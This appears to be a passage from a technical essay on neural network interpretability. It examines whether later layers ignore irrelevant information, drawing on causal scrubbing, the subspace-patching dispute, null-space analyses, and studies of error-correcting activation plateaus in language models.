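Redwood Research acknowledges that the procedure cannot rule out every incorrect hypothesis. A hypothesis that every detail of the input is relevant will pass, because it permits no replacements that could lower performance. Average performance can also stay level if some replacements raise it and others lower it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that the procedure uses the algorithm only to choose replacements and never intervenes on the algorithm itself. It therefore doesn't check that changing a feature changes the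 output as the algorithm predicts, so the second half of the causal test is still necessary.

### The verdict depends on the division

Suppose a representation has two units, h = (s + n, n), where s is what the task needs and n is irrelevant variation. The output is h₁ − h₂, which always equals s.

With s = 2 and n = 5, the units are (7, 5) and the output is 2. Changing n to 1 in both units gives (3, 1), and the output is still 2. But changing n to 1 only in the second unit gives (7, 1) and an output of 6, and changing it only in the first gives (3, 5) and an output of −2.

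The later computation reads each unit that contains n, but not the direction in which n moves h. Changing n moves h along (1, 1), while the output depends only on movement along the perpendicular direction (1, −1), so the two units' responses to n cancel.

A deletion experiment would give a misleading result here. The best linear probe for n reads only the second unit, so a researcher would delete n by setting that unit to zero. The output would jump from 2 to 7, and the network would appear to use n, even though n doesn't affect the output on any real input.

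An input with s = 6 and n = 1 produces exactly the state (7, 1), and 6 is the correct output for it, so the state can't be dismissed as artificial. The problem is that replacing only the second unit changes the value of s that the two units jointly encode.

The representation can also be described by the pair (h₁ − h₂, h₂), which equals (s, n) and contains the same information. Swapping the second member of this pair while holding the first fixed never affects the output. Geiger, Harding and Icard call such a change of variables "recarving" the system. A claim that later layers ignore a nuisance must therefore specify how the representation is divided into variables, because that determines what a swap holds fixed. One can ignore n when predicting behaviour on ordinary inputs, but not when planning to remove the second unit to save computation.

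### Bypass paths and unnatural activations

A swap can miss an effect if the same information also reaches the output another way. Suppose a network lowers its score for "mug" only if two separate parts of the representation both indicate night. Swapping the nighttime value of just one part into a daytime run has no effect, so each part appears unused, even though changing from noon to night lowers the score.

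Mediation analysis, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat as a special case of causal abstraction, provides a check. The total effect is the change in output when the whole input changes from noon to night. The indirect effect is the change when only the chosen part takes its night value. If the whole effect passes through that part, the two are equal. In this example, the indirect effect is zero for each part but the total effect is not, so the individual swaps have missed some way in which the input affects the output.

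Hu, Jiang and colleagues cite work showing that when researchers disable an attention head, later components can partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies between inputs. If an intervention on a component has a small effect, the component might therefore do little, or other components might be able to replace it. Researchers can distinguish these cases by holding the other components at their original values during the intervention.

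The opposite error is to treat a large effect as evidence of use when it comes only from activations the network never normally produces. For instance, setting an activation to zero may disrupt the later layers even if they never use its variation between inputs. Mainly for this reason, Redwood Research takes replacement activations from other inputs, which keeps each activation in its normal range but breaks its connection to the current input.

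But values that are each normal can still form an unusual combination. For example, putting b from a night photograph into a run on a noon photograph may produce a representation that matches no possible photograph. Replacing the whole representation at a cut avoids this. A researcher who swaps only part of it can check whether the combined vector is close to vectors that real inputs produce.

### The subspace-patching dispute

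Unnatural combinations are a particular danger when a researcher searches for a direction to swap instead of choosing it beforehand. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how such a search can find a direction that changes the output but plays no part in the network's normal computation.

Their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden units h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit varies with x but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero. The third passes x to the output.

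When x = 1, h = (1, 0, 1). Replacing the third unit's value with its value for an input of 5 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two units, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first unit is disconnected from the output, but its value differs between the two inputs, and the swap moved part of this difference into the second unit, which is normally dormant. A researcher who saw only the output might conclude that x normally reaches it through the first two units.

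In a test for shielding, this could make later layers appear to use a nuisance variable that they ignore. For example, lighting might vary only along disconnected directions, but a search for a swap that affects the label could combine one of these with a dormant direction.

Makelov and colleagues found a case in GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives something to someone. The model should continue with "Mary", whichever name came first. Earlier research found that attention heads in the model's middle layers signal the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to find and copy the other name. Makelov and colleagues searched layer 8 for directions that would make the model answer "John" when they swapped in the values along them from the same sentence with the names reversed.

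The researchers measured the percentage reduction in the gap between the two names' scores. A reduction of more than 100% means that "John" now scores higher on average. They also counted how often the answer changed.

| Part swapped at layer 8 | Reduction in the gap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
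| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden layer are disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect the MLP's output. Swapping the whole layer didn't help. The direction found by the search lost most of its effect when its disconnected part was removed, while the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect under the same test.

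The residual stream result also illustrates the earlier point about divisions. The order of the names is a nuisance, because reversing it throughout the sentence doesn't change the right answer. But reversing only the position signal at layer 8 makes the model copy the wrong name, just as changing n in only one unit gave the wrong value of s.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the third unit of the toy network, which is supposed to be faithful, would also fail the check for a disconnected part. They calculate that without the unit's disconnected part, a swap from 1 to 5 moves the output only to 1.8, or 20% of the full effect.

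The result of this calculation depends on the vector's length. Removing the disconnected part leaves a vector shorter than 1, which Wu and colleagues use without rescaling, whereas Makelov and colleagues define swaps with vectors of length 1. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, the swap gives an output of 5, the full effect, so the third unit passes. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes too, because the toy network has a single output and only one direction can affect it. We therefore can't tell from the toy network whether the check works. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating its hidden layer would exchange the roles of the faithful and misleading directions.

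Wu and colleagues' other objections concern the real models. They think a method that changes only 4.2% of answers has found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often perform the same function, and that three with an effect of this size would together change the answer. Both positions are reasonable for their own purposes, but a shielding test should count the 46.7% as an effect that needs explaining, because the test is meant to detect any influence, not just changed answers.

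In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may just force one answer and would probably fail on other facts. They recommend fitting directions on many examples and testing them on new ones.

The remaining disagreement is partly about description. Wu and colleagues compare the toy network to computing x − x + x, where one can regard either positive term as the copy that reaches the output. Makelov and colleagues accept that a layer could contain two real signals that normally cancel. But they expect such directions to appear in every MLP between two communicating components, and they find it implausible that real signals would cancel in all of them.

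The two sides later moved closer. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). That version adds that the effect appears strongest when the search overfits a small dataset, and describes swaps in the residual stream as safer.

For a shielding test, it therefore makes sense to choose how to divide the representation before looking at the output, or at least to test the division on inputs that weren't used to find it. If swapping a small part has a large effect but swapping the whole component has none, the effect may come from a dormant direction or from breaking a cancellation, and neither would show that the nuisance normally affects the output.

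### Nuisances nobody thought to vary

A network that passes the causal test for lighting may still respond to the colour of the table, or to a combination of factors that nobody varied together.

Causal scrubbing helps here because replacing one mug photograph's representation with another's changes many factors together. But it can only use variation in the dataset. If every mug in the dataset is on a table, no replacement will show how the later layers respond to a mug on grass.

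Rare failures are easy to miss even within the dataset. If 3,000 independent random swaps all leave the output unchanged, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such swaps would change it. If one lamp in 10,000 causes an error, a test of this size will probably miss it.

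## Do later layers ignore irrelevant information that is still present?

Trained networks retain much of the irrelevant information from their inputs. If their answers stay the same when that information changes, the later layers must not be responding to it. Whether they respond to a small change depends on the direction in which it moves the activations.

### Directions that have no effect

Let h be the representation of a photograph, and let m(h) be a number that summarises the output, such as the score for "mug" minus the score for "dog". The gradient g lists how fast m changes as each activation increases. If a change in lighting moves the representation by a small amount δ, then

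m(h + δ) − m(h) ≈ g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d.

To first order, a change in lighting doesn't affect the output if the shift δ it causes in h is orthogonal to the output's gradient with respect to h. For example, if the output is h₁ − h₂, the gradient is (1, −1), so moving h along (1, 1) has no effect.

In a representation with 4,096 activations, the directions orthogonal to one output's gradient span 4,095 dimensions, so irrelevant information can vary in many ways without changing that output to first order. But a classifier with 1,000 classes has 999 independent score differences, and a nuisance that changes none of them must be orthogonal to all of their gradients.

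The sum can be zero because every term is zero, or because positive and negative terms cancel. Cancellation is more fragile, since weakening one of the terms lets the nuisance affect later computation.

A larger change can also affect the output, because the gradient describes only small changes around h. Suppose m = h₁ + ReLU(h₂ − 1) and h = (3, 0). The gradient is (1, 0), so a nuisance that moves only h₂ satisfies the condition. Raising h₂ to 0.5 leaves m at 3, but raising it to 3 increases m to 5. For a change of any size, the exact effect is the average of g·δ along the straight line from h to h + δ, with the gradient recalculated at each point. The gradient also differs between photographs, so lighting may have no effect on the output for one photograph but change it for another.

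### Null spaces in the brain

Neuroscientists have looked for such directions in the motor system. *Cortical activity in the null space* (Lebedev, 2017) describes an experiment by Kaufman and colleagues in which monkeys could see a target but had to wait for a signal before reaching for it. During the wait, neurons in two motor areas changed their firing according to the direction of the coming reach. The muscles did not respond, even though these areas send signals to the spinal cord.

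The standard explanation was that this activity is a weaker version of the movement signal that stays below a threshold. Kaufman and colleagues proposed in 2014 that it instead lies in the muscles' null space, the set of activity patterns whose effects on the muscles cancel out. Lebedev objects that this proposal appears to contradict some earlier results.

The same idea applies to communication between brain areas. *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution* suggests that many patterns of activity in premotor cortex would evoke the same activity in primary motor cortex. Semedo and colleagues reported in 2019 that activity in visual area V2 followed only a small set of the activity patterns in V1, which they called a communication subspace. These were not the patterns that varied most in V1.

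Evidence from eye movements points to a different mechanism. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, found that preparatory firing in one area predicted the later movement, which counts against the null-space explanation there. They propose that the area's output controls how strongly the eyes respond to visual motion. If the response is this gain multiplied by the motion, changing the gain has no effect until something moves. Similarly, a nuisance variable in a network might have no effect on later layers only until another input changes.

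Activity does not stay in a null space automatically. In the circuit model of *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, preparatory activity strayed outside the null space early on, so the hand drifted. Adding a penalty for premature movement produced networks whose preparatory activity stayed within the null space.

### The case against progressive filtering

Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, argues that networks can use information selectively without removing what is irrelevant. They can keep a factor in many units and combine those units' effects differently for each output. This differs from a common picture of deep networks, in which early layers extract detail, deeper layers discard whatever the task doesn't need, and the last layer computes the answer from what remains.

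To test whether background information survives, Shu blended natural textures into the backgrounds of 1,024 bird photographs at 5% strength, leaving every pixel of the bird unchanged. Shu then divided a layer's units into four fixed blocks and, for each block, estimated the layer's response to the edit twice, once from the units in the block and once from all the units outside it. Each estimate consisted of 16 coordinates. If only one block had carried the background information, the two estimates would have been unrelated.

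The two estimates agreed much better when they came from the same photograph than when they came from different photographs with the same texture edit. Cosine similarity was higher by 0.56 to 0.60 in the third of four stages of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, by 0.40 to 0.42 early in its last stage, and by 0.87 to 0.88 halfway through ViT-B/16, an image transformer. The 16 coordinates captured 42%, 14% and 49% of the responses at these three layers.

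So the effect of the background is spread redundantly over many units well into the network. But Shu did not measure how much background information each layer loses, so the layers might still filter out part of it.

To find out what later computation does with the background, Shu split its effect on the output into contributions t₁, t₂, …, each equal to part of a unit's or group's change multiplied by the matching part of the gradient. The ratio

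R = (t₁ + t₂ + …)² / (t₁² + t₂² + …)

is below 1 if the contributions tend to cancel and above 1 if they reinforce one another. Contributions of 3 and −2 give 1/13, or about 0.08, and contributions of 3 and 2 give about 1.9. If the signs are random, R averages 1.

Shu applied this to a ResNet-18 that recognises pet breeds, dividing its 512 final channels by whether they raise or lower the score of the predicted class. R averaged 0.906 over 444 photographs for background changes and 1.089 for changes to the animal. The two groups of channels therefore opposed each other slightly more when the background changed, although R was below 1 in only 266 of the photographs.

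This falls well short of ignoring the background. When Shu treated all 512 channels separately, R for the same background changes was 9.26, so the individual contributions mostly reinforced one another. Shu presents the two results as compatible, since contributions can reinforce one another within each group while the groups' totals partly cancel. That is mathematically correct, but it means R depends heavily on the grouping.

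R also doesn't measure the size of the remaining effect. Under strong blur, the squared net effect of the background rose from 0.0035 to 0.0056, even though its two-group R fell from 0.906 to 0.619, a drop that suggests better cancellation. The network's accuracy fell from 88% to 26%.

In another test on four bird classifiers, Shu added a direction estimated from the texture edits to a middle layer and compared the contributions of different routes through the later layers. These contributions reinforced one another in ResNet-18 (R = 1.16), ResNet-50 (1.75) and the transformer Swin-T (1.11). They cancelled strongly only in ViT-B/16 (0.284), but random directions gave almost the same value there (0.277). The later layers of ViT-B/16 therefore seem to cancel most changes added to the middle layer, not background changes in particular.

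The study's clearest null result follows from the architecture of ViT-B/16. The classifier reads only one special position of the final layer, so changing the image positions in that layer had no effect on the output for any of the 1,024 photographs. The background can still affect the output, because earlier layers can already have copied background information into the special position.

The background is also hard to describe as one direction that later layers either read or ignore. In the final pooled layer of the bird-classifying ResNet-18, the average direction of change for a given texture accounted for only 1.5% of the response. That direction correctly predicted whether the edit would raise or lower a class score difference in 55% of trials, barely better than guessing, while the gradient calculated for each photograph was right in 73%.

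### One factor under different queries

A nuisance that moves both units equally does not change h₁ − h₂, but it does change h₁ + h₂. A classifier can have both kinds of output because each class has its own weights. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, but a different question changes its attention and activations, and therefore the gradient.

Keeping information that may turn out to be irrelevant can also help a language model. The activations at a passage's tokens cannot depend on a question that comes after the passage, so a detail removed there would be unavailable for answering any question that requires it.

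Shu tested this in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, using prompts that give two named entities attributes, such as colours, and ask about one of them. The retained information was whether the two entities have the same attribute. Shu estimated a direction for this from prompts asking about one entity, then tested it on prompts asking about the other. In each of four separate blocks of activations, the direction perfectly separated matching from non-matching cases for all 256 new pairs of names in both models.

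Shu then added the same small change along such a direction under two prompt styles, Direct and Alias. A selection score measured how the change affected the choice between two colour words, taking into account which entity the prompt asked about. In Qwen, the score for "red" and "blue" was 0.0065 logits with Direct prompts and −0.0018 logits with Alias prompts, so the same change pushed the choice in opposite directions. The model chose the right word 82% of the time with Alias prompts, so it was still doing the task despite the reversal.

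In Llama, the effect on "red" and "blue" was similar in both styles. For "orange" and "purple", it fell from 0.0023 to 0.0001, which Shu could not distinguish from zero. This looks most like a case where the model retains a factor but does not use it for one query. However, Llama was only 63% accurate in that condition, so it may instead have been failing at the task.

These effects are tiny, since a change of 0.0065 logits alters the odds between two words by less than 1%. The prompt styles also differ in wording, length and the position of the query, so Shu does not attribute the reversal to a change in the gradient alone. The relation between the entities is relevant to this task, so the experiment is evidence that a model can use the same information differently, but not that it ignores information it doesn't need.

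Shu's interventions on individual units test the cancellation idea more directly. If one group of units contributes 5 to an edit's effect and another contributes −3, the total effect is 2. Weakening the second group by 10% raises the total to 2.3, so the edit has more effect even though one group responds to it less.

Shu looked for opposing groups of this kind in ViT-B/16. Groups of neighbouring units gave no clear result, so Shu used one set of photographs to select scattered units and tested them on 264 others. Each group contained 384 of the 3,072 hidden units in a layer. Weakening the first group's response to a background edit by 10% increased the edit's average effect on the score difference between two bird species by 0.00019 logits, but decreased its effect for a second pair of species by 0.00011. Weakening the second group's response instead decreased the effect for the first pair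 by 0.00008 and increased it for the second by 0.00041.

Because Shu read both score differences from the same run, a group's role must depend on which output is considered. This held on average, but only 97 of the 264 photographs showed the first group's pattern, and 115 showed the second's.

Experiments that remove channels to save computation support the more general point that what a unit contains does not determine how much it matters. In one layer of ResNet-50, Shu ranked removed channels by how much of their variation the remaining channels could not reproduce. This ranking had a correlation of 0.42 with the benefit of restoring each channel. Including the next layer's weights raised the correlation to 0.997, but without the signed interactions between contributions it was only 0.33.

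### Removing what the current task does not need

Saha and colleagues provide a cleaner behavioural test using small recurrent networks. Each network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a cue that determines which of the two it should report, so the irrelevant factor changes from trial to trial.

They trained a matrix Q to convert the network's 256 hidden activations h into new coordinates z = Qh, divided into a motion part, a colour part and a leftover part. They adjusted Q until a linear readout could perform the motion task from the motion part and the colour task from the colour part. To test the division, they ran the network on new trials and, at every time step, set one part to zero and converted the result back to hidden activations with the inverse of Q.

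| Part removed | Accuracy on motion trials | Accuracy on colour trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Leftover | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Removing the relevant part reduced the network's accuracy to nearly the 50% expected from guessing, while removing the irrelevant part lowered it by only 2.6 to 3.6 percentage points. Accuracy therefore depends little on the irrelevant part, but this doesn't show that later layers ignore it, since an unusual value there might still change the answer.

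The separation appeared only when the directions in Q did not have to be at right angles. Random matrices that stretched space by the same amounts produced almost no separation, as did matrices trained on shuffled answers. The result therefore depends on the network's structure, not just on the flexibility of Q.

Removing the leftover part, which is what remains after extracting the information for both tasks, lowered accuracy by about 15 points on each, so we can't assume it is irrelevant to them. Saha and colleagues conclude that it contains or supports information that the tasks share or that is also in the other parts. Some of the drop may instead come from setting so many coordinates to zero, since the motion and colour parts had at most 50 dimensions each in their tests of subspace size.

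Linear regression found one direction that predicted the strength of the motion evidence and another for colour, each explaining about 77% of the variation. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, even though the network used this information, because the computation used a larger subspace.

Saha and colleagues also separated content from artistic style in image models, and meaning from grammar in language models. They tested each separation by checking which images or sentences lay close together in each part of the representation, but they did not remove either part while the model was running. Style can therefore occupy a separate subspace, but it is still unknown whether image classifiers ignore that subspace.

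### Sensitivity is not the same as use

Finding the directions where the gradient is large does not establish that later layers ignore the rest, although the orthogonality condition might suggest that it does. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) reports measurements on language models that show why.

Bell calculated the gradient of the prediction loss at a middle layer for many texts and found the 128 directions along which these gradients were largest overall. Bell then ran the model with either only those directions of the residual stream kept or only those directions removed. The table gives the median change in the next-token probabilities, measured as KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes.

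| Model | Width of residual stream | Only the 128 directions kept | The 128 directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 2.97 | 5.85 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 4.26 | 7.01 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 2,048 | 3.05 | 0.006 |
| Phi-2 | 2,560 | 1.44 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 5.29 | 0.065 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 10.54 | 0.201 |

In the newer models, removing the most sensitive directions hardly changed the predictions, while keeping only those directions ruined them. In GPT-2, removal did more damage. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-2 XL has more parameters than TinyLlama. The number of directions matters too. With 32 instead of 128, GPT-2 Small showed the same pattern as the newer models, with a divergence of 5.18 when only those directions were kept and 2.28 when they were removed.

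Bell also swapped parts of the representation between 25 pairs of prompts in Mistral-7B. Replacing the sensitive part of prompt A's representation with prompt B's left the most likely next token unchanged in 96% of cases. Replacing the rest instead moved the probabilities close to B's, although the top token matched B's in only 52% of cases. The predictions depended mostly on the part with low sensitivity.

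For example, suppose the output is 100u + v, where u varies between prompts by 0.001 and v by 10. The output is 100 times more sensitive to u, but the variation in v changes it 100 times more. The first-order condition accounts for both sensitivity and variation by multiplying the gradient by the change that the nuisance makes.

That still doesn't explain why the models tolerate losing the sensitive part altogether. Bell points out that the local approximation would predict a large effect, because the removal is a big change in the directions where small changes matter most. The later layers apparently recover from it in a way the gradient cannot predict. Bell defines the representation as the residual stream at the last position, so later layers may also retrieve what they need from earlier positions.

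A further problem is that, for models with at least 7 billion parameters, Bell estimated the sensitive directions from only 200 texts. When Bell split 400 texts into two halves and repeated the procedure on each, the 128 directions from one half captured over 99% of the gradient variation in that half, but only 5% to 7% in the other. Random directions would be expected to capture about 3%. The experiment on these models may therefore be close to removing 128 arbitrary directions out of several thousand, which might do little damage anyway. The results for TinyLlama and Phi-2 are better evidence because Bell used 2,000 texts for them.

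Bell tried to protect users' prompts by adding noise to stored activations, which in principle contain the whole prompt. If a prompt's details lay mostly in directions that later layers don't read, noise there could hide them without affecting the model's predictions. Bell tested 1,536 combinations of noise, model and layer. None preserved the model's top prediction at least half the time while keeping an attacker from identifying the prompt more than half the time. This doesn't show that later layers read all the details, because an attacker can use any difference between prompts, including relevant ones.

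### A network with a separate memory

Bell also built the separation into a new architecture, the split-memory transformer. Each layer has a narrow trunk of 64 or 128 activations and a wide memory that holds the rest. The trunk can write freely to the memory, but the memory affects the trunk only through a connection that starts at 1% strength and can change during training. The output layer reads only the trunk.

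In split models with about 90 million parameters, 128 directions captured over 99% of the gradient variation, compared with 21% to 24% in an ordinary transformer of the same size. With a 64-activation trunk, the split model's loss was 6.08 nats per token, compared with 4.23 for the ordinary model, so on a geometric average it gave the correct next token about one sixth of the probability that the ordinary model did. Across models from 30 million to 1 billion parameters, the split models' loss was 1.18 to 2.15 nats per token higher.

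Even in this design, the memory can still affect the output, because its information can enter the trunk through the weak connection. Nothing in the training directs irrelevant information to the memory, either. The architecture limits how strongly the output depends on most of the activations, but does not determine which information they hold.

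## Do networks damp small disturbances in their activations?

The way a network stores information can itself produce errors, so later layers may have to handle disturbances even when the input doesn't change in irrelevant ways. These errors can grow from layer to layer unless something shrinks them.

### Interference between features

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "contains a dog". Researchers often assume that each feature has its own direction, and that the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present. A space with d dimensions has room for at most d directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents more than d features, which researchers call superposition, some of the directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting interference,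 in which reading out one feature also picks up any overlapping features that are present.

Suppose a network represents "mug", "dog" and "lamp" with two activations, as arrows of length 1 spaced 120° apart. If a photograph contains only a dog, the readout for "mug" is cos 120° = −0.5 instead of 0. A ReLU turns the −0.5 back into 0. But if the photograph contains a dog and a lamp, the readout for "dog" is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 instead of 1, and a ReLU doesn't correct that error. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once.

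In a deep network, what matters is how each layer treats the errors it receives. If a layer adds an error of 0.1 and multiplies the incoming error e by a, the outgoing error is

a·e + 0.1.

Suppose each layer multiplies the error it receives by a and adds 0.1. With a = 0.5, the error goes from 0.1 to 0.15 to 0.175 and settles at 0.2. With a = 1.2, it reaches 0.1 × (1.2²⁰ − 1)/0.2 ≈ 18.7 after 20 layers. If a feature's value is 0 when absent and 1 when present, the two can still be told apart with an error of 0.2 but not with an error of 18.7.

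*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes networks designed to deal with this problem. One computes the logical AND of every pair among m features with roughly m^(2/3) neurons, instead of one neuron per pair. Error-correction layers make it possible to stack many such computations. A deep network of width d can then imitate a logic circuit of width about d^1.5, as long as few of the circuit's values are 1 at any time.

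A correction layer can only handle errors up to a certain size. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), which restates the theorem, gives this limit as inversely proportional to the square root of the number of features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network with four times as many features therefore tolerates errors half as large.

A simple correcting function shows why damping must have a limit. Let g(x) be 0 when x is below 0.3, 1 when x is above 0.7, and 2.5(x − 0.3) in between. This function corrects an absent feature's value from 0.2 to 0 and a present feature's value from 0.8 to 1. But between 0.3 and 0.7, it multiplies differences by 2.5. A signal buffer must also enlarge differences in its middle range. If five layers in a row apply g, an input of 0.49 ends at 0 and an input of 0.51 ends at 1.

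These constructions prove that a network could correct interference, but they don't show that training produces such a network. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) examines a small trained network that resembles the theory, and leaves open whether anything like the correction layers appears in deeper trained networks. Very shallow networks may not need correction layers, because in the construction of *Circuits in Superposition 2* the largest errors appear only from the second layer onward, when signals that leaked into inactive circuits return as noise.

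### Plateaus around real activations

If language models correct errors in this way, a small change to a real activation should have little effect on the output. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested this in GPT-2 Small in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They took the residual stream after the first layer, at the last position of a 10-token text, and rotated it towards a random direction while keeping its length fixed. They then ran the remaining layers and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, using KL divergence.

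When Heimersheim and Mendel rotated a real activation vector, the model's output probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which moves the vector by roughly two thirds of its length. When they started from a random vector with the same statistics as real activations, the probabilities began to change immediately. They called the flat stretch around a real activation a plateau. Their explanation is that a real activation contains perhaps 100 of 20,000 possible features, and that a random push changes many features by amounts too small to pass the threshold below which the network corrects them.

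They also warned that the result could simply mean that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unusual activations. They found, too, that pushes towards another real activation affected the output sooner than random pushes. Heimersheim later became less confident in this second finding because differences between the baselines may explain much of it.

### Stable regions between prompts

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved between two real activations instead of in a random direction.

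1. Run the model on two prompts and record their residual streams after the first layer, A and B, at the last position.
2. Run the first prompt again, but replace A with A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α from 0 to 1.
3. Measure the distance d(α) between the resulting final-layer activations and those of the unchanged run.
4. Divide by d(1), so that every curve runs from 0 to 1.

For the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the curve for Qwen2-0.5B was nearly flat, jumped, and then was nearly flat again. Janiak and colleagues interpret the flat parts as two stable regions and the jump as the boundary between them.

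Janiak and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. In randomly initialised OLMo models, the curves were close to straight lines. The jump became sharper during training and was sharper in larger models. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

The curve was instead nearly straight for two prompts with similar meanings, which ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". Janiak and colleagues take this as a sign that both prompts lie in one region. But dividing by d(1) removes the size of the change, and untrained models also give straight curves, so a straight curve alone cannot show that the prompts share a region.

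Because of the same division, the flat parts do not establish damping in the strict sense, in which disturbances shrink. Suppose the later layers enlarge every difference by a factor of 3 within a region and by a factor of 30 at its edge. The curve would still have two flat parts and a jump, although no disturbance shrank. Stable regions are therefore evidence only that a network multiplies some disturbances by a much smaller factor than others.

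### Artificial activations

If a plateau forms around any combination of a few features, then combining a few features should produce an activation with a plateau. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large learned set. These directions, called latents, are candidates for the model's features.

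They replaced each latent present in a real activation with a different latent at the same strength. They chose replacements that occur about as often as the originals, and in a more careful version they also reproduced the angles between the strongest latent and the others.

When they pushed real activations towards these artificial ones, the careful version behaved much like a real target. On average, the output changed fastest after 43 steps, compared with 41 for a real target and 52 for a random one. But when they started from the artificial activations and pushed in random directions, the plateaus were weaker than around real activations. The careful version's plateaus were about as strong as those around random vectors, and the simpler version's were weaker.

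This counts against the idea that any sparse mixture of features sits on a plateau. It doesn't refute error correction, though, because the latents may not be the features that GPT-2 uses, and the artificial combinations may never occur in text.

### Replications on current models

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found a similar difference in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They drew a circle around the origin through two activation vectors, sent points on the circle through several layers, and measured how fast the output moved as the angle changed. Between two real activations, they found a zone where the output moved quickly, separating two slower zones that they call basins. Between two artificial activations with matching statistics, they usually found no fast zone.

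Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model. (AUROC is the chance that a random real pair has a higher barrier than a random artificial pair, so guessing would give 0.5.) As with stable regions, though, a basin is slow only relative to its surroundings.

Finlayson and colleagues also connected the basins to behaviour. They made Llama continue English text in Chinese by steering, which adds a vector to the activations to change the output. Adjusting the steering strength for each token so that the activation landed in the neighbouring basin worked better than the best fixed strength. On web text from outside the tuning collection, the share of non-Chinese tokens fell from 8.2% to 6.6%, and the share of Chinese tokens rose from 74.8% to 77.9%.

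Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested a more specific prediction. A network that corrects interference should respond to a push along one feature's direction but suppress a mixture of several small pushes. They compared pushes along single directions with pushes along mixtures of two in six models from different families. One direction was the average difference in activations between sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home".

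Suppose a push has components x₁ and x₂ along the two directions, each measured relative to the size that leaves the plateau on its own. They fitted the edge of the plateau with the curve

|x₁|^p + |x₂|^p = 1.

If p = 2, the edge of the plateau is a circle, and an equal mixture of two pushes leaves the plateau at the same size as a single push. If p is very large, the mixture must be 41% larger to leave. In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for directions based on meaning and between 1.97 and 2.02 for the control directions. In the other five models, p was also above 2.

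The effect is consistent but small. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture needs to be only about 5% bigger than a single push. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expect p to be higher for the true features. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4, and it fell to 2.3 to 2.6 when they tilted the directions moderately away from the true ones. They also report from preliminary work that a high p is not enough to identify a feature.

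### Rival explanations

Some of the flatness comes from measuring the output with KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small change. If two words are equally likely, changing the difference between their scores by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.00125, and changing it by 1 gives 0.12, 96 times as much. Giglemiani and colleagues found a step-shaped KL curve even when they changed the activations just before the output, where no layers remained to correct the change.

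This can't be the whole explanation, because Janiak and colleagues measured distances between activations, which don't have this problem. But Giglemiani and colleagues found that a plateau measured this way isn't flat, because the distance rises in a straight line from the start and steepens only later. The disturbance therefore still reaches the last layer, so the network may damp it but doesn't erase it.

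Normalisation and softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, could also cause the plateaus. When one attention score is far above the rest, its weight stays near 1 even if the score changes, so softmax can flatten a response by itself. Untrained models contain both operations and have nearly straight curves, so the architecture alone doesn't produce plateaus. But training could push attention into the range where softmax is flat.

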